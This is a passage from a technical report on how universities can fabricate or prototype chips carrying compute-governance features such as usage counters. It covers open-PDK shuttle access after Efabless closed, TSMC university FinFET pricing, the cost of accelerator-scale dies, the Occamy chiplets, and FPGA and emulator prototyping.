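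The designs also went to SkyWater again in June, through a service from the design-software company Cadence. That run supplied 40 bare chips per slot, enough for Tiny Tapeout to test the designs but too few to send one to every customer.

People who had paid for boards could either borrow an IHP chip or receive equivalent space and boards on a later run. Most customers could therefore get a working chip eventually, but a student who needed measurements from TT09 for a thesis in summer 2025 would not have had them.

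Open PDKs made this recovery easier. The SKY130 PDK remained public after Efabless closed, so Tiny Tapeout could submit the same layouts through Cadence. If Efabless had controlled access to a confidential kit, its customers would have needed new agreements first.

### Where customers can go in late 2026

Jeff DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem, both formerly of Efabless, started ChipFoundry to restore access to SKY130. In September 2025 it bought Efabless's technology, including 15 patents (ChipFoundry, 2025). To limit its risk, ChipFoundry goes ahead with a run only if customers fill at least half the slots, and it decides two months before the final deadline, according to Tiny Tapeout. Otherwise, the designs wait for the next run.

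The first run, in September 2025, passed this test early. ChipFoundry has since accepted Tiny Tapeout designs for one more run in 2025 and three in 2026.

Cadence's service also provides access to SKY130. It costs $10,000 for up to about 18.6 mm² and delivers 40 bare chips, according to SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon*. Designs have to pass Cadence's commercial rule checker, so a group that relies entirely on free software can't use the service without help.

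Tim Ansell, who had worked on the free shuttles at Google, founded wafer.space after the closure. It sells space on GF180MCU runs and launched at $7,000 for 1,000 chips of about 20 mm² each. Its third run, *GF180MCU Run 3*, adds a quarter-size slot of 4.9 mm², which costs $2,000 for early buyers and $3,000 after that, still for 1,000 chips. The default ring of pins leaves 1.73 mm² of the smaller slot for the circuit. For another $1,500, wafer.space mounts the chips on small circuit boards. Europractice sells the same process at €830 per mm² with a 6 mm² minimum, so its smallest fee is €4,980.

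With 1,000 chips, a group can run experiments that it could not run with 40. If it tests 40 copies of a usage counter and finds none faulty, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If it tests 1,000 and finds none faulty, that limit falls to 0.3 percent. The group would also have plenty of chips to destroy in tampering experiments. But all 1,000 come from the same run, so they would not show how much the counter varies between runs.

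The first run was about two months late. wafer.space had planned to ship on March 15, 2026, and had the cut wafers by April 19. Ansell (2026) wrote in *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived* on May 28 that customers should have received their first samples.

IHP's free runs in 2024 and 2025 had the most restrictive terms. The German government paid for them on the condition that nobody sold the chips. IHP kept ownership, and Tiny Tapeout could lend the chips to customers only in the European Union and Switzerland, for up to two years. Halfacree reported in *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs* that borrowers could not use the chips commercially or pass them to anyone else without written approval. An inspector in Washington or Beijing could have read every file for such a chip but could not have received the chip itself. Tiny Tapeout offered remote testing instead, but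 that does not let an inspector examine the silicon.

IHP planned two paid open-source runs a year from 2026 on, each dependent on enough orders. It had already canceled a run in fall 2025, and the HeiChips design had to wait for a later one.

### How far access has recovered

Tiny Tapeout's records are the best measure because it uses all three foundries. Its four public runs in 2024, all through Efabless, closed with 862 designs. In 2026 it has closed nine public runs with 1,892 designs. The table uses Tiny Tapeout's listed dates and counts and excludes its test runs.

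| Supplier | Process | Designs in 2026 | Share | Expected time from closing to shipment |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| ChipFoundry | SKY130 | 1,301 | 69% | 7 to 10 months |
| IHP | IHP 130 nm | 406 | 21% | 12 to 13 months |
| wafer.space | GF180MCU | 185 | 10% | 6 months |

Before Efabless closed, Tiny Tapeout's runs usually took seven to nine months from the close of submissions to shipment. A student can still get a small digital design made about as easily as in 2024, and has a choice of foundries. The figures are weaker evidence about research chips, because most Tiny Tapeout designs fill a few tiles and many come from courses and workshops.

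The recovery still depends heavily on SkyWater, which makes more than two-thirds of these designs. ChipFoundry and Cadence, though separate companies, both rely on SkyWater to make their SKY130 wafers. In summer 2026 the quantum-computing company IonQ bought SkyWater, mainly to secure a supply of quantum chips. SkyWater's chief executive promised to keep serving all its foundry customers, according to *IonQ Completes Acquisition of SkyWater Technology*, a company press release published by The Quantum Insider. The open runs have continued so far, and on November 30 Tiny Tapeout closed two chips with 497 designs for ChipFoundry's latest shuttle. But student chips are a small business for a foundry, and IonQ could decide it has better uses for the factory's capacity.

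The brokers are small too. wafer.space sells its slots through crowdfunding campaigns, the first of which raised $55,500. Tiny Tapeout relies on sponsors, including ChipFoundry and a Swiss program called SwissChips. Runs that attract too few customers now tend to be postponed or canceled before fabrication starts. That is less damaging than a company collapsing with the wafers half finished, but a research group still can't count on a particular date.

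A group can protect itself by keeping its RTL independent of any one process, as the move to IHP in March 2025 showed. This works less well for security experiments. A group that has measured how a circuit leaks information through its power consumption in SKY130 would have to repeat the measurements after moving to GF180MCU, because the cells and wiring would be different.

### OpenTitan blocks on GF180MCU

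Security hardware has started to appear on these runs. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the small secure circuit that a larger system relies on to check its firmware and protect its keys. Zedulo TestChip1 ports two OpenTitan blocks to GF180MCU. It was one of 52 designs on a Tiny Tapeout test chip that went to wafer.space's first run in November 2025. Other researchers have used different hardware to test OpenTitan's resistance to attack.

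The design bridges two common serial connections, UART and SPI. A computer sends bytes to the chip over UART, the chip passes them on over SPI, and any reply comes back the same way. The test in Tiny Tapeout's *Zedulo TestChip1* is to send bytes and watch for them at the other end.

Ansell (2025) writes in *Tiny Tapeout* that the project shows designers can reuse trustworthy hardware blocks across different processes. He wrote this two days before submissions closed, so it describes the project's aim, not a result from silicon. If the chip passes bytes correctly, it will show that the OpenTitan code still works after synthesis for a different factory. It will not test encryption, key storage or resistance to tampering, which a serial bridge does not need.

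Other small designs come closer to what a license counter needs. The same test chip includes a one-bit physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a value specific to each chip. Many such bits could replace a stored key. On an IHP run in March 2026, Corey Hahn submitted an accelerator that typically takes 335 clock cycles to compute a modular inversion, a calculation used in elliptic-curve digital signatures, according to Tiny Tapeout's *TTIHP26a wrap up!*. A group combining such parts into a complete license counter could use wafer.space's quarter-size slot, which has room for about five copies of Petrie's block.

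## What advanced-node fabrication costs and what a university can buy

The open processes are cheap, but they are several generations older than those used for current AI accelerators. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and B200 with FinFET processes newer than its 7 nm process. A university that wants to measure a license counter in similar transistors has to buy space from a commercial foundry and accept its conditions. The newest process with a published university price is TSMC's 7 nm. The smallest slot costs €49,050, about 13 times the smallest fee at 65 nm, and provides 2 mm² of silicon, compared with the H100's 814 mm².

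### The TSMC University FinFET Program

TSMC opened its FinFET processes to universities in February 2023. At launch, it promised broad access to a 16 nm design kit for teaching, but offered manufacturing at 16 nm and 7 nm to a narrower group, "leading IC researchers" (TSMC, 2023).

Universities apply through a regional partner. Europractice's *TSMC University FinFET Program* describes the procedure for Europractice members and universities in North America. The university sends an application form to imec, and TSMC reviews it, so a group with enough money can still be rejected. If TSMC approves, the university receives a confidentiality agreement and then downloads the design files from imec's secure platform. Europractice's leaflet *TSMC 90, 65, 55, 40, 28, 22, 16 & 7 nm* (2026) classes 7 nm as a "leading node" that only selected universities can use.

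The program has separate kits for teaching and for making test chips. The teaching kit covers 16 nm and comes with tutorials and complete cell libraries, but no factory will manufacture a design made with it. Muse Semiconductor's *TSMC University FinFET Program* lists an access fee of $1,000. A class could use the teaching kit to lay out a usage counter and see how large and fast it would be. Europractice restricts this kit to teaching, so a research group that wanted to publish such results would probably need a test-chip kit.

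The test-chip kits cover 16 nm and 7 nm. They include cell libraries, input/output cells and memory compilers, which generate memory blocks of whatever size the designer needs. The compilers would be useful for a guarantee processor, since memory takes up a lot of chip area in the open processes.

The confidentiality terms are stricter than those for older nodes. Muse Semiconductor requires a new three-way agreement even if the university already has one, and each user must sign an acknowledgement before seeing TSMC's files. A university can keep the 16 nm kit on its ordinary servers if it limits access to authorized people. But it must install the 7 nm kit on computers with no connection to the rest of its network, and staff can use them only from a room with identity checks at the door and audiovisual monitoring. If rival governments wanted to inspect the layout of a 7 nm guarantee processor,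 their engineers would presumably need TSMC's permission and have to work in that room.

### Prices at 16, 12 and 7 nm

The table combines the program's prices with Europractice's discounted 2026 rates for GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process. The shared slots are Europractice's mini@sic and Muse Semiconductor's equivalent.

| Process | Broker | Smallest slot | Fee | Fee per mm² |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
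| TSMC 7 nm | Europractice | 2 mm² | €49,050 | €24,525 |
| TSMC 7 nm | Muse Semiconductor | 2 mm² | $62,000 | $31,000 |
| TSMC 16 nm | Europractice | 4 mm² | €59,550 | €14,888 |
| TSMC 16 nm | Muse Semiconductor | 4 mm² | $75,000 | $18,750 |
| TSMC 16 nm, shared | Europractice | 1 mm² | €16,850 | €16,850 |
| TSMC 16 nm, shared | Muse Semiconductor | 1 mm² | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | Europractice | 4 mm² | €100,000 | €25,000 |
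| GlobalFoundries 12 nm, shared | Europractice | 1 mm² | €33,000 | €33,000 |

The cheapest way to use a FinFET process is therefore the shared 16 nm slot at €16,850, about twice the smallest 28 nm fee. Outside the program, the same slot costs €26,592 at Europractice's discounted price, so the program cuts the price by more than a third. Because of TSMC's university pricing, 12 nm silicon from GlobalFoundries costs slightly more per square millimeter than 7 nm silicon from TSMC, although the 7 nm process is more advanced.

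Europractice's 2026 calendar has only two runs at 7 nm, compared with six full-size runs at 16 nm and four at GlobalFoundries' 12 nm.

### Processes newer than 7 nm

Universities have no public price list for nodes below 7 nm. TSMC's university program offers only 16 nm and 7 nm. TSMC added 2 nm to its commercial CyberShuttle in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans MPW Expansion to 2nm in 2027* (2026).

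Samsung also offers chip companies newer nodes than it is known to offer universities. Its commercial shuttles reached 4 nm in 2024 and 2025, and it plans to add 2 nm in 2027. DIGITIMES counted four runs at 4 nm in one year and three at 5 nm. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Holds Foundry and SAFE Forum in Korea* reported in 2023 that the company had provided free 28 nm runs since 2021 through a design center at KAIST, a Korean university. Samsung also offered 14 nm runs to Korean universities and planned to extend them to universities abroad.

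Intel is more open to universities in principle. It says its foundry shuttle uses its leading-edge technologies and is available to "select customers and university partners", but it lists neither nodes nor prices. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany made a 4 mm² chip called Callisto through Intel's university program. KIT reports that the program chose its participants competitively and that the chip uses Intel 16, a 16 nm FinFET process. A US defense program called RAMP-C has supported test chips on Intel's newer 18A process, but Intel names only commercial and defense customers for that process.

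At least one academic center has designed a chip for a process more advanced than 7 nm. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center designed Cinco Ranch TC1, a general-purpose processor, for Intel 3, which Intel markets as 3 nm class. DQIndia's *Barcelona Zettascale Lab advances European technological sovereignty* describes it as the first chip from an academic setting to use that process. The team booted Linux on it in May 2025, received a batch of 500 chips by July, and ran them at up to 1.25 GHz.

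Other groups could not easily copy this. Barcelona Supercomputing Center has a joint laboratory with Intel, and its announcement, *BSC and INTEL announce a joint laboratory*, puts the investment at up to €400 million over ten years, shared between Intel and the Spanish government. Even so, the designers had no direct access to Intel 3 and evaluated their design on a comparable process. Someone with access, presumably at Intel, must have finished the layout. That is a drawback for a security block like Petrie's, because its protection depends partly on the exact position of its transistors.

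Most academic work happens at much older nodes. In the United States, Northwest AI Hub's *Upcoming CXR Shuttle* advertises a 2026 research run at 28 nm as "advanced node", and applicants had to compete for places even on that run.

### A die the size of an H100

Europractice charges €2,384 for each extra 0.1 mm² at 7 nm, or €23,840 per mm². At that rate, a die as large as the H100 would cost:

```
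€49,050 + (814 − 2) × €23,840 ≈ €19.4 million
```

This only illustrates the scale, because no shuttle offers that much area. A lithography machine can expose a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². An 814 mm² design would fill nearly all of it and leave no room on the masks for other customers' designs, so its owner would order a private run and negotiate a price with the foundry.

The die in this calculation would also hold fewer transistors than an H100. *Occamy* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) lists the H100 at 80 billion transistors and its predecessor, the 7 nm A100, at 54 billion in 826 mm². The A100 therefore has about 65 million transistors per mm². At that density, an 814 mm² die would hold about 53 billion.

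The smallest 7 nm slot would hold about 131 million transistors, roughly one six-hundredth of the H100's total. A real test chip would probably hold fewer, because its pins take up much of the small area and students have less time than Nvidia's engineers to pack the cells tightly. An academic 16 nm chip in the same comparison has about 21 million transistors per mm².

A governance feature on its own would fit easily in 131 million transistors, but an accelerator would not. There is room for more than 3,000 copies of Petrie's security block, about a third of the 10,000 he wants in an accelerator. Scheffler and colleagues' figures imply that each of the A100's 108 processing units, the repeated cores that do its arithmetic, occupies about 3.7 mm². A slot of that size would cost about €90,000. A university could therefore afford the silicon for one core of that size with security blocks inside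 it, but it would need a core design, and Nvidia does not publish its own.

### What goes into the price of a commercial accelerator

An accelerator maker pays some costs once per design, such as engineering and masks, and others for every chip. Universities struggle with the one-time costs, but the best public figures cover the per-chip costs.

In *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the research group Epoch AI estimates the production cost of Nvidia's B200, which contains two large logic dies. Epoch AI drew on public reports, analysts' estimates and company disclosures. Nvidia does not publish the real figures.

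| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---:|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Two logic dies | less than $960 |
| Losses from failed packages, power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $1,500 |
| Total | $6,400 |

The $1,500 is what remains after subtracting the other items. The total covers only the chip module, not the server or network, and leaves out research and development, software and Nvidia's profit.

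Epoch AI bases its figure for the logic dies on a price of $17,000 for a 300 mm wafer, which fits about 64 dies of 800 mm². It assumes that between 40 and 70 percent of them work, most likely 60 percent, which gives 38 good dies at about $450 each. Newer processes cost more. TrendForce cites market estimates of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $24,000 to $25,000 for a 2 nm wafer. A university would pay €19.4 million at the shuttle rate for a die that costs Nvidia a few hundred dollars in wafer space, though the shuttle rate also has to cover masks and setup.

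**Masks.** Foundries rarely disclose what a mask set costs at these nodes, but shuttle prices allow a rough guess. At the 7 nm university rate, customers would pay about €20 million in total to fill a whole 858 mm² field, or about €10 million to fill half of it. The masks and wafers for such a run therefore probably cost millions of euros. This guess could be far off in either direction, since TSMC may subsidize universities or profit from them.

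**Engineering.** Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in 2024 that the research and development budget for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, was "something like" $10 billion, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA spent $10 billion on developing its next-generation Blackwell GPU*. Huang's remark was offhand and covered a whole family of products without a breakdown, so the figure can't serve as the price of designing one chip. Epoch AI assumes Blackwell shipments of 4.5 to 5 million units, which would put the $10 billion at about $2,000 to $2,200 per unit. A university can't spread its design costs over that many chips and has to cover them from a grant.

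**Licensed blocks and software.** An accelerator needs circuits that even large companies often license, such as its memory controller. It also needs commercial design software and, once built, a compiler and libraries for programming it. Vendors usually negotiate these licenses in private.

**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other, right beside the processor. Epoch AI puts the price of the current type at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, so 32 gigabytes would cost about $500, which any research group could afford. Using the memory is harder, because the processor needs a matching controller and a physical interface, the analog circuitry that drives thousands of very fast signals. Someone also has to persuade a memory maker to supply and support a handful of stacks.

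**Advanced packaging.** The memory connects to the processor through wires too fine for an ordinary circuit board. Both usually sit on an interposer, a slice of silicon that contains only wiring. TSMC's version is CoWoS. If a finished package fails its test, the maker loses the processor dies and the memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes that between 65 and 95 percent of B200 packages work. Nvidia can spread such losses over millions of units, but a university with 20 good dies might have to risk most of them while learning to assemble its first working package.

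### Occamy and other large academic chips

With enough help from companies, universities can overcome most of these obstacles on a smaller scale. Occamy, from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, has two 73 mm² chiplets made in GlobalFoundries' 12 nm FinFET process. Each connects to 16 gigabytes of HBM through a 65 nm interposer. Together they have 432 small arithmetic cores and can run a complete language model, GPT-J, at up to 490 tokens a second.

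The project began with an offer from a foundry. PULP Platform's *Occamy*, the project's own page, explains that GlobalFoundries approached the researchers after they had presented a concept design at a 2020 conference. The sponsors then supplied most of what a university would find hardest to buy:

- GlobalFoundries provided access to its process, expert advice and the budget for the silicon.
- Rambus provided the memory controller design and helped to integrate it.
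- Micron supplied the HBM.
- Synopsys provided licenses and support for the design software.
- Avery provided a simulation model of the memory for design verification.

The European Union's supercomputing program also contributed funding. At Europractice's current rate of €25,000 per mm², the 73 mm² chiplet would cost about €1.8 million to fabricate, excluding the interposer, memory and assembly.

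A team of fewer than 25 people took less than 15 months to go from project start to tapeout in July 2022, according to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026). That is at most about 31 person-years. The team built on open-source cores the group had been designing and reusing for years. Zhang, Gürkaynak and colleagues, in *RISC-V Silicon at Scale in Academia*, count more than 70 tapeouts on the same platform, at nodes down to 7 nm.

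The packaging required its own design work. Scheffler and colleagues had to route the memory connections in wires 2.5 micrometers wide, and in places the wiring filled nearly all the available space. The interposer was 120 micrometers thick, so the team built a 12-layer carrier board to protect it and fit it into a standard processor socket. They connected the two chiplets with a simple digital link that carries about 0.07 terabits a second, compared with 14.4 terabits a second for the corresponding link in Nvidia's B200.

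Occamy is still much smaller and slower than a commercial accelerator such as the H100. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026), a doctoral thesis, gives the size of each chiplet as 600 million gate equivalents, where one gate equivalent is the area of a simple four-transistor gate. The two chiplets therefore have room for roughly 5 billion transistors in total, about 6 percent of the H100's count. The H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, is about 320 times Occamy's.

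Scheffler, Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI*, describe two successors, neither of which has been fabricated. For Ramora, again at 12 nm, they laid out the computing part and estimated the rest. Ogopogo is a concept with four 112 mm² chiplets at 7 nm. Fabricating one of these chiplets would cost about €2.7 million at the university program's price. Scheffler and colleagues estimate that Ogopogo would do 19 percent more arithmetic per square millimeter than the B200, after adjusting for the difference in process, and conclude from this that the remaining gap is largely due to die size.

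That conclusion holds better for scientific computing than for AI, because the comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic. AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and Nvidia's chips contain special circuits for those formats. The H100 is about 30 times as fast at 8 bits as at 64, while Occamy is 8 times as fast. Increasing die size is also the change universities can least afford.

Occamy is only partly open to inspection. The team has published the RTL of the computing cores, internal connections and link between chiplets. But the standard cells came from Arm and the memory interface from Rambus, and outsiders cannot freely examine either. The memory interface occupies a quarter of each chiplet and is on the path where a flexHEG interlock would have to check traffic. A group that built an interlock there would need its own license and could not show inspectors the complete circuit.

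Scheffler and colleagues see no quick solution. The most advanced open PDK they mention is a recent 55 nm kit from the Chinese company ICsprout, and only the foundries can decide to release kits for newer processes. Open versions of the fast memory and chiplet interfaces are also hard to produce because specialists have to redesign the analog parts for each process.

The published RTL fills one gap for research on governance features by including a processor core that a university may modify. Occamy's basic unit is a cluster of nine cores that occupies 1 mm² at 12 nm. A group could add a license counter to one cluster and fabricate it in a 4 mm² slot at 16 nm for €59,550. The counter would control real floating-point circuits in FinFET silicon. However, the cluster would have no HBM, and all its data would have to come through the test chip's ordinary pins.

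## How FPGA prototypes and emulators stand in for a chip

Before paying €59,550 to fabricate a cluster with a license counter, a group would normally run the same RTL on an FPGA. The design software produces a working circuit in hours, and the group can correct a mistake in a few more hours without paying a second fabrication fee. An FPGA can reproduce what the RTL does at every clock cycle. But the circuit is larger and slower than it would be in fixed silicon, and the largest FPGA on sale holds only a small fraction of an H100.

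### Inside an FPGA

An FPGA is a grid of logic blocks, memories and arithmetic units, with wiring that the user can reconfigure. Most of the logic consists of lookup tables. *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018) describes a lookup table as a memory whose address lines are the circuit's inputs. A two-input table has four entries. It behaves as an AND gate if they contain 0, 0, 0 and 1, and as an OR gate if they contain 0, 1, 1 and 1. Large FPGAs commonly use six-input tables, each of which can replace any circuit with six inputs and one output.

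The last line of the usage counter's code keeps the chip enabled while the 32-bit allowance is above zero. It needs seven lookup tables. Six check up to six bits each, and the seventh combines their results. Flip-flops beside the tables hold the allowance.

Multiplication and storage would use up lookup tables quickly, so FPGAs also contain fixed blocks for both. The Agilex 7 FPGA in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) has 4,510 arithmetic blocks, 7,110 small memory blocks and 487,200 logic modules. Programmable switches join short wires into the connections a circuit needs, and this wiring takes up most of the chip. A file called a bitstream contains the setting of every table, block and switch, so engineers can change the circuit by loading a different bitstream.

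### From RTL to a running prototype

The software synthesizes the RTL into lookup tables instead of a factory's standard cells. It then places each table, routes each connection, and writes the bitstream. *FoldSim* (Wang, Rout and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 5 to 12 hours for three GPU designs.

Some parts of a chip have no equivalent in lookup tables, so engineers replace them first. *Shift Left for Firmware*, by the engineering firm Promwad, describes the usual changes. Engineers slow the clock from 1 or 2 GHz to between 10 and 50 MHz for a complex chip. They replace the analog blocks, the clock generators and the physical interfaces that drive fast links with simple models or the FPGA's own versions. On-chip memories go into the FPGA's memory blocks, and the memory on the FPGA board replaces the accelerator's HBM. A signing key that the finished chip would keep in fuses must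 be stored elsewhere.

Replacing the memory can distort the results. *FireAxe*, by Whangbo, Lim and colleagues, gives the example of a chip that runs at 1 GHz and waits 100 nanoseconds, or 100 clock ticks, for data from memory. On an FPGA at 100 MHz with the same memory, the wait is only 10 ticks. Programs then finish in fewer ticks than they would on the real chip, and a meter that counts ticks would report too little usage.

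FireSim, an open-source system from the University of California, Berkeley, solves this by separating simulated time from real time. Extra circuitry lets the design advance one tick only when all its inputs for that tick have arrived. If the simulated memory is meant to take 100 ticks to respond, the design receives its data 100 ticks later, however long the FPGA's own memory took. The tick counts then match those of a chip made from the same RTL, as long as the memory model is accurate.

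Such models can be accurate. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with Ramulator, an established memory simulator, by running 11 programs under five memory settings. Total tick counts differed by less than 1 percent in 40 of the 55 cases, and by 3.5 percent at most. Among other simplifications, their model by default leaves out refresh, the regular pauses in which a memory chip rewrites its contents.

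### The gap between FPGAs and fixed silicon

The best-known measurement is from Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*. (An ASIC is a chip with a fixed circuit.) They implemented a set of circuits twice, once on a 90 nm FPGA and once in 90 nm standard cells. For circuits that used only lookup tables and flip-flops, the average differences were:

| | FPGA compared with standard cells |
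|---|---|
| Area | 35 times as large (range 17 to 54) |
| Delay | 3.4 times as long on the fastest grade of the FPGA, 4.6 times on the slowest |
| Power used in switching | 14 times as high |

Kuon and Rose attribute the area gap mainly to the programmable wiring. In a model of another FPGA, they calculated that the lookup tables and flip-flops took up only 3.4 percent of the area, which would by itself make the FPGA about 29 times as large. The fixed blocks narrow the gap because a multiplier on an FPGA is much the same circuit as one on any other chip. Circuits that used both multiplier and memory blocks were on average 18 times as large on the FPGA, but the blocks did little to increase speed.

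These figures are almost 20 years old. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, implemented three neural network designs on FPGAs and as ASICs, and the FPGA versions were still slower and took up more area. Wiring is still a large part of the reason FPGAs are slower. According to *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025), signals in realistic FPGA designs often spend two to five times as long in the wiring as in the logic.

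Whangbo and colleagues ran into the same limit with a large processor core. The core and its nearest memories would occupy 1.56 mm² in a 16 nm process, so they would fit easily in the €59,550 slot. The design needed about 81 percent of the lookup tables on a large data-center FPGA, but the software could not find paths for all the connections, even at a clock rate of 10 MHz. The team had to split the core across two FPGAs.

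*Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) notes that FPGAs can nevertheless compete with GPUs on some AI tasks. In those cases, engineers design a circuit specifically for the task and the FPGA. Engineers prototyping an accelerator can't do this, because the prototype has to reproduce the accelerator's own circuit.

Kuon and Rose's area results vary so widely that a group can't find the silicon area of its usage counter by dividing the FPGA area by 35. The right divisor could be 17 or 54, so the group would do better to synthesize the RTL with the PDK of the intended process.

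### Software, FPGAs and emulators compared

An ordinary computer can simulate RTL, but only very slowly for large designs. Whangbo and colleagues ran a 24-core processor in a commercial simulator at 1,260 ticks a second. Wang and colleagues report that multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices on a GPU with four large cores took 26 hours in software simulation and 4.24 seconds on an FPGA. Based on their figures, the software simulation ran at only about 70 ticks a second.

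A design that fits on one FPGA can run at tens or even hundreds of megahertz. AMD markets its VP1902 as the world's largest FPGA. *Prodigy S8-100 Logic System-VP1902 Prototyping*, from the prototyping-system maker S2C, puts the chip's capacity at 100 million gates. S2C's *Get S8-100 Single + Full Vivado® License* advertised a system with one VP1902 and a software license at a promotional price of $84,500. Smaller FPGA boards cost much less and are enough for a license counter.

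Larger designs have to be split across several FPGAs, which slows them down. A signal takes hundreds of nanoseconds to travel from one FPGA to another. If the two halves of a design depend on each other at every clock cycle, the whole system has to wait for that signal every cycle. *Lotus* (Elsabbagh, Emer and Sanchez) estimates that each FPGA then runs at about a hundredth of the speed it could reach alone. FireAxe, which extends FireSim to split designs across FPGAs, reached between 0.2 and 1.6 MHz. Its software is open source and the cables cost about $25 each, but the FPGAs are expensive. *ZynqParrot* (2025) estimates that a local equivalent of the Amazon cloud machines that FireSim uses may cost tens of thousands of dollars.

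FireSim avoids most of this delay when it simulates separate computers on a network. It has simulated 1,024 four-core servers on 256 FPGAs at 3.42 MHz. The simulated network cables had a delay of 2 microseconds, so the FPGAs didn't need to exchange data at every tick. A group studying limits on links between accelerators could use the same method if each simulated accelerator fit on one FPGA. The method wouldn't work for splitting a single accelerator across several FPGAs, because its parts are too closely connected.

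Chip companies use commercial emulators, which can hold a complete accelerator. Cadence builds the Palladium Z3 from custom processors and lists its capacity as 48 billion gates. Synopsys (2025) reports that its ZeBu Server 5 can handle more than 60 billion gates, and Synopsys (2026) has since announced updates that increase its speed and capacity by up to a factor of two. Nvidia used Palladium emulators and Cadence's FPGA-based Protium systems to develop Blackwell. According to Design & Reuse, Nvidia has the largest Palladium installation, and Jensen Huang has said that Blackwell would not exist without it.

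Emulators still run at a few megahertz at most, and preparing a large design can take days or weeks. Elsabbagh and colleagues describe them as "expensive and unavailable for academic research". To compare their own simulator with a commercial emulator, they had to estimate the emulator's speed from FireAxe's published results. A university that wants to emulate a full accelerator would probably need an industrial partner that has an emulator.

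The table compares the four methods. The third column shows how long each would take to simulate one minute of a chip that runs at 1.8 GHz.

| Method | Simulated speed | One minute at 1.8 GHz | Capacity | Academic access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, large designs | 70 to 1,260 Hz | 3 to 50 years | Depends on the computer's memory | Free programs available |
| One FPGA | 10 to 100 MHz | 18 minutes to 3 hours | Up to about 100 million gates | Good; the largest costs $84,500 |
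| Several FPGAs, FireAxe | 0.2 to 1.6 MHz | 19 to 150 hours | Depends on the number of FPGAs | Open software, expensive hardware |
| Commercial emulator | A few MHz at most | 10 hours or more | More than 60 billion gates | Poor |

At 10 MHz, a prototype is 180 times slower than the chip, so each minute of real operation takes three hours. A 30-day training run would take about 15 years. Tests of a governance feature can be much shorter, but some still need billions of ticks. Suppose a 32-bit allowance starts full and falls by one at each tick. It reaches zero after 2.4 seconds on the chip, 7 minutes on the prototype and 39 days in software at 1,260 ticks a second.

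Long runs can also reveal faults that short ones miss. Whangbo and colleagues split their 24-core processor across five FPGAs. It booted Linux, but when they ran larger programs, it failed after 3 billion clock cycles because of an unknown error in the RTL of its cores. The FPGAs ran the design at 0.58 MHz and reached the failure in under two hours, while the commercial software simulator would have needed about four weeks.

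### How many FPGAs an accelerator would fill

There is no exact way to convert a chip's transistors into FPGA capacity. ServeTheHome's *AMD VP1902 is Leviathan FPGA Doubling the Previous-Gen Largest FPGA* passes on a rule of thumb from people in the industry, that four transistors correspond to about one FPGA gate, and warns that the ratio varies a lot. With S2C's capacity figure, the H100's 80 billion transistors come to:

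```
80 billion / 4           = 20 billion gates
20 billion / 100 million = 200 FPGAs
```

The same method gives 135 FPGAs for the A100's 54 billion transistors. Wang and colleagues' work allows a second estimate for that chip. They designed a GPU with cores similar to the A100's and estimated that eight of them, with their shared memory, would need 15.1 million lookup tables, or about 1.88 million each. The A100 has 108 such cores, and the VP1902 has 8.46 million tables, according to CNX Software's *AMD Versal Premium VP1902 SoC FPGA provides 18.5M logic cells*:

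```
108 × 1.88 million         = 203 million tables
203 million / 8.46 million = 24 FPGAs
```

The two results differ by a factor of almost six. The first is probably too high, because many of an accelerator's transistors are in its memories, which an FPGA can hold in its fixed memory blocks. The second is certainly too low. It leaves out the memory controllers, the links to other chips and whatever else Nvidia's cores contain, and it assumes engineers can use every lookup table. If they could use only 60 percent, the A100 would need 40 FPGAs. An H100, with about one and a half times as many transistors, would need about 60.

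An H100 would thus fill roughly 60 to 200 of the largest FPGAs, and a two-die B200 perhaps twice as many. At $84,500 each, the FPGAs for an H100 would cost $5 million to $17 million, not counting the cost of connecting them. The upper figure is close to the €19.4 million that an H100-sized die would cost at the 7 nm shuttle rate.

Academic systems are well below this size. According to Promwad, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's Makinote connects 96 smaller FPGAs and can emulate up to 750 million cells. Even one part of an accelerator can be too large for a typical university laboratory to emulate. Elsabbagh and colleagues estimate that a 256 by 256 grid of multipliers, modeled on the one in Google's TPU accelerator, would need about 30 FPGAs.

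### Vortex, a GPU small enough to prototype

Researchers therefore prototype a much smaller accelerator. They also need to be able to change its RTL, which rules out Nvidia's commercial GPUs. Nvidia has published the design of a small deep-learning accelerator, and *FireBridge* (2026) cites a project that ran it in FireSim alongside a processor. Researchers working on GPUs often use Vortex, an open-source design that has its own compiler and can run programs written in OpenCL, a standard language for GPUs.

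Tine, Elsabbagh and colleagues (2021) fitted up to 32 *Vortex* cores on one FPGA. At 200 MHz, these could do 25.6 billion floating-point operations a second. The cores were much simpler than Nvidia's, which are called streaming multiprocessors. *Decoupled Control Flow and Data Access in RISC-V GPGPUs* (2025) likens a Vortex core to a streaming multiprocessor with only one of its internal processing blocks. Researchers choose the number of cores and the number of threads per core before building the design.

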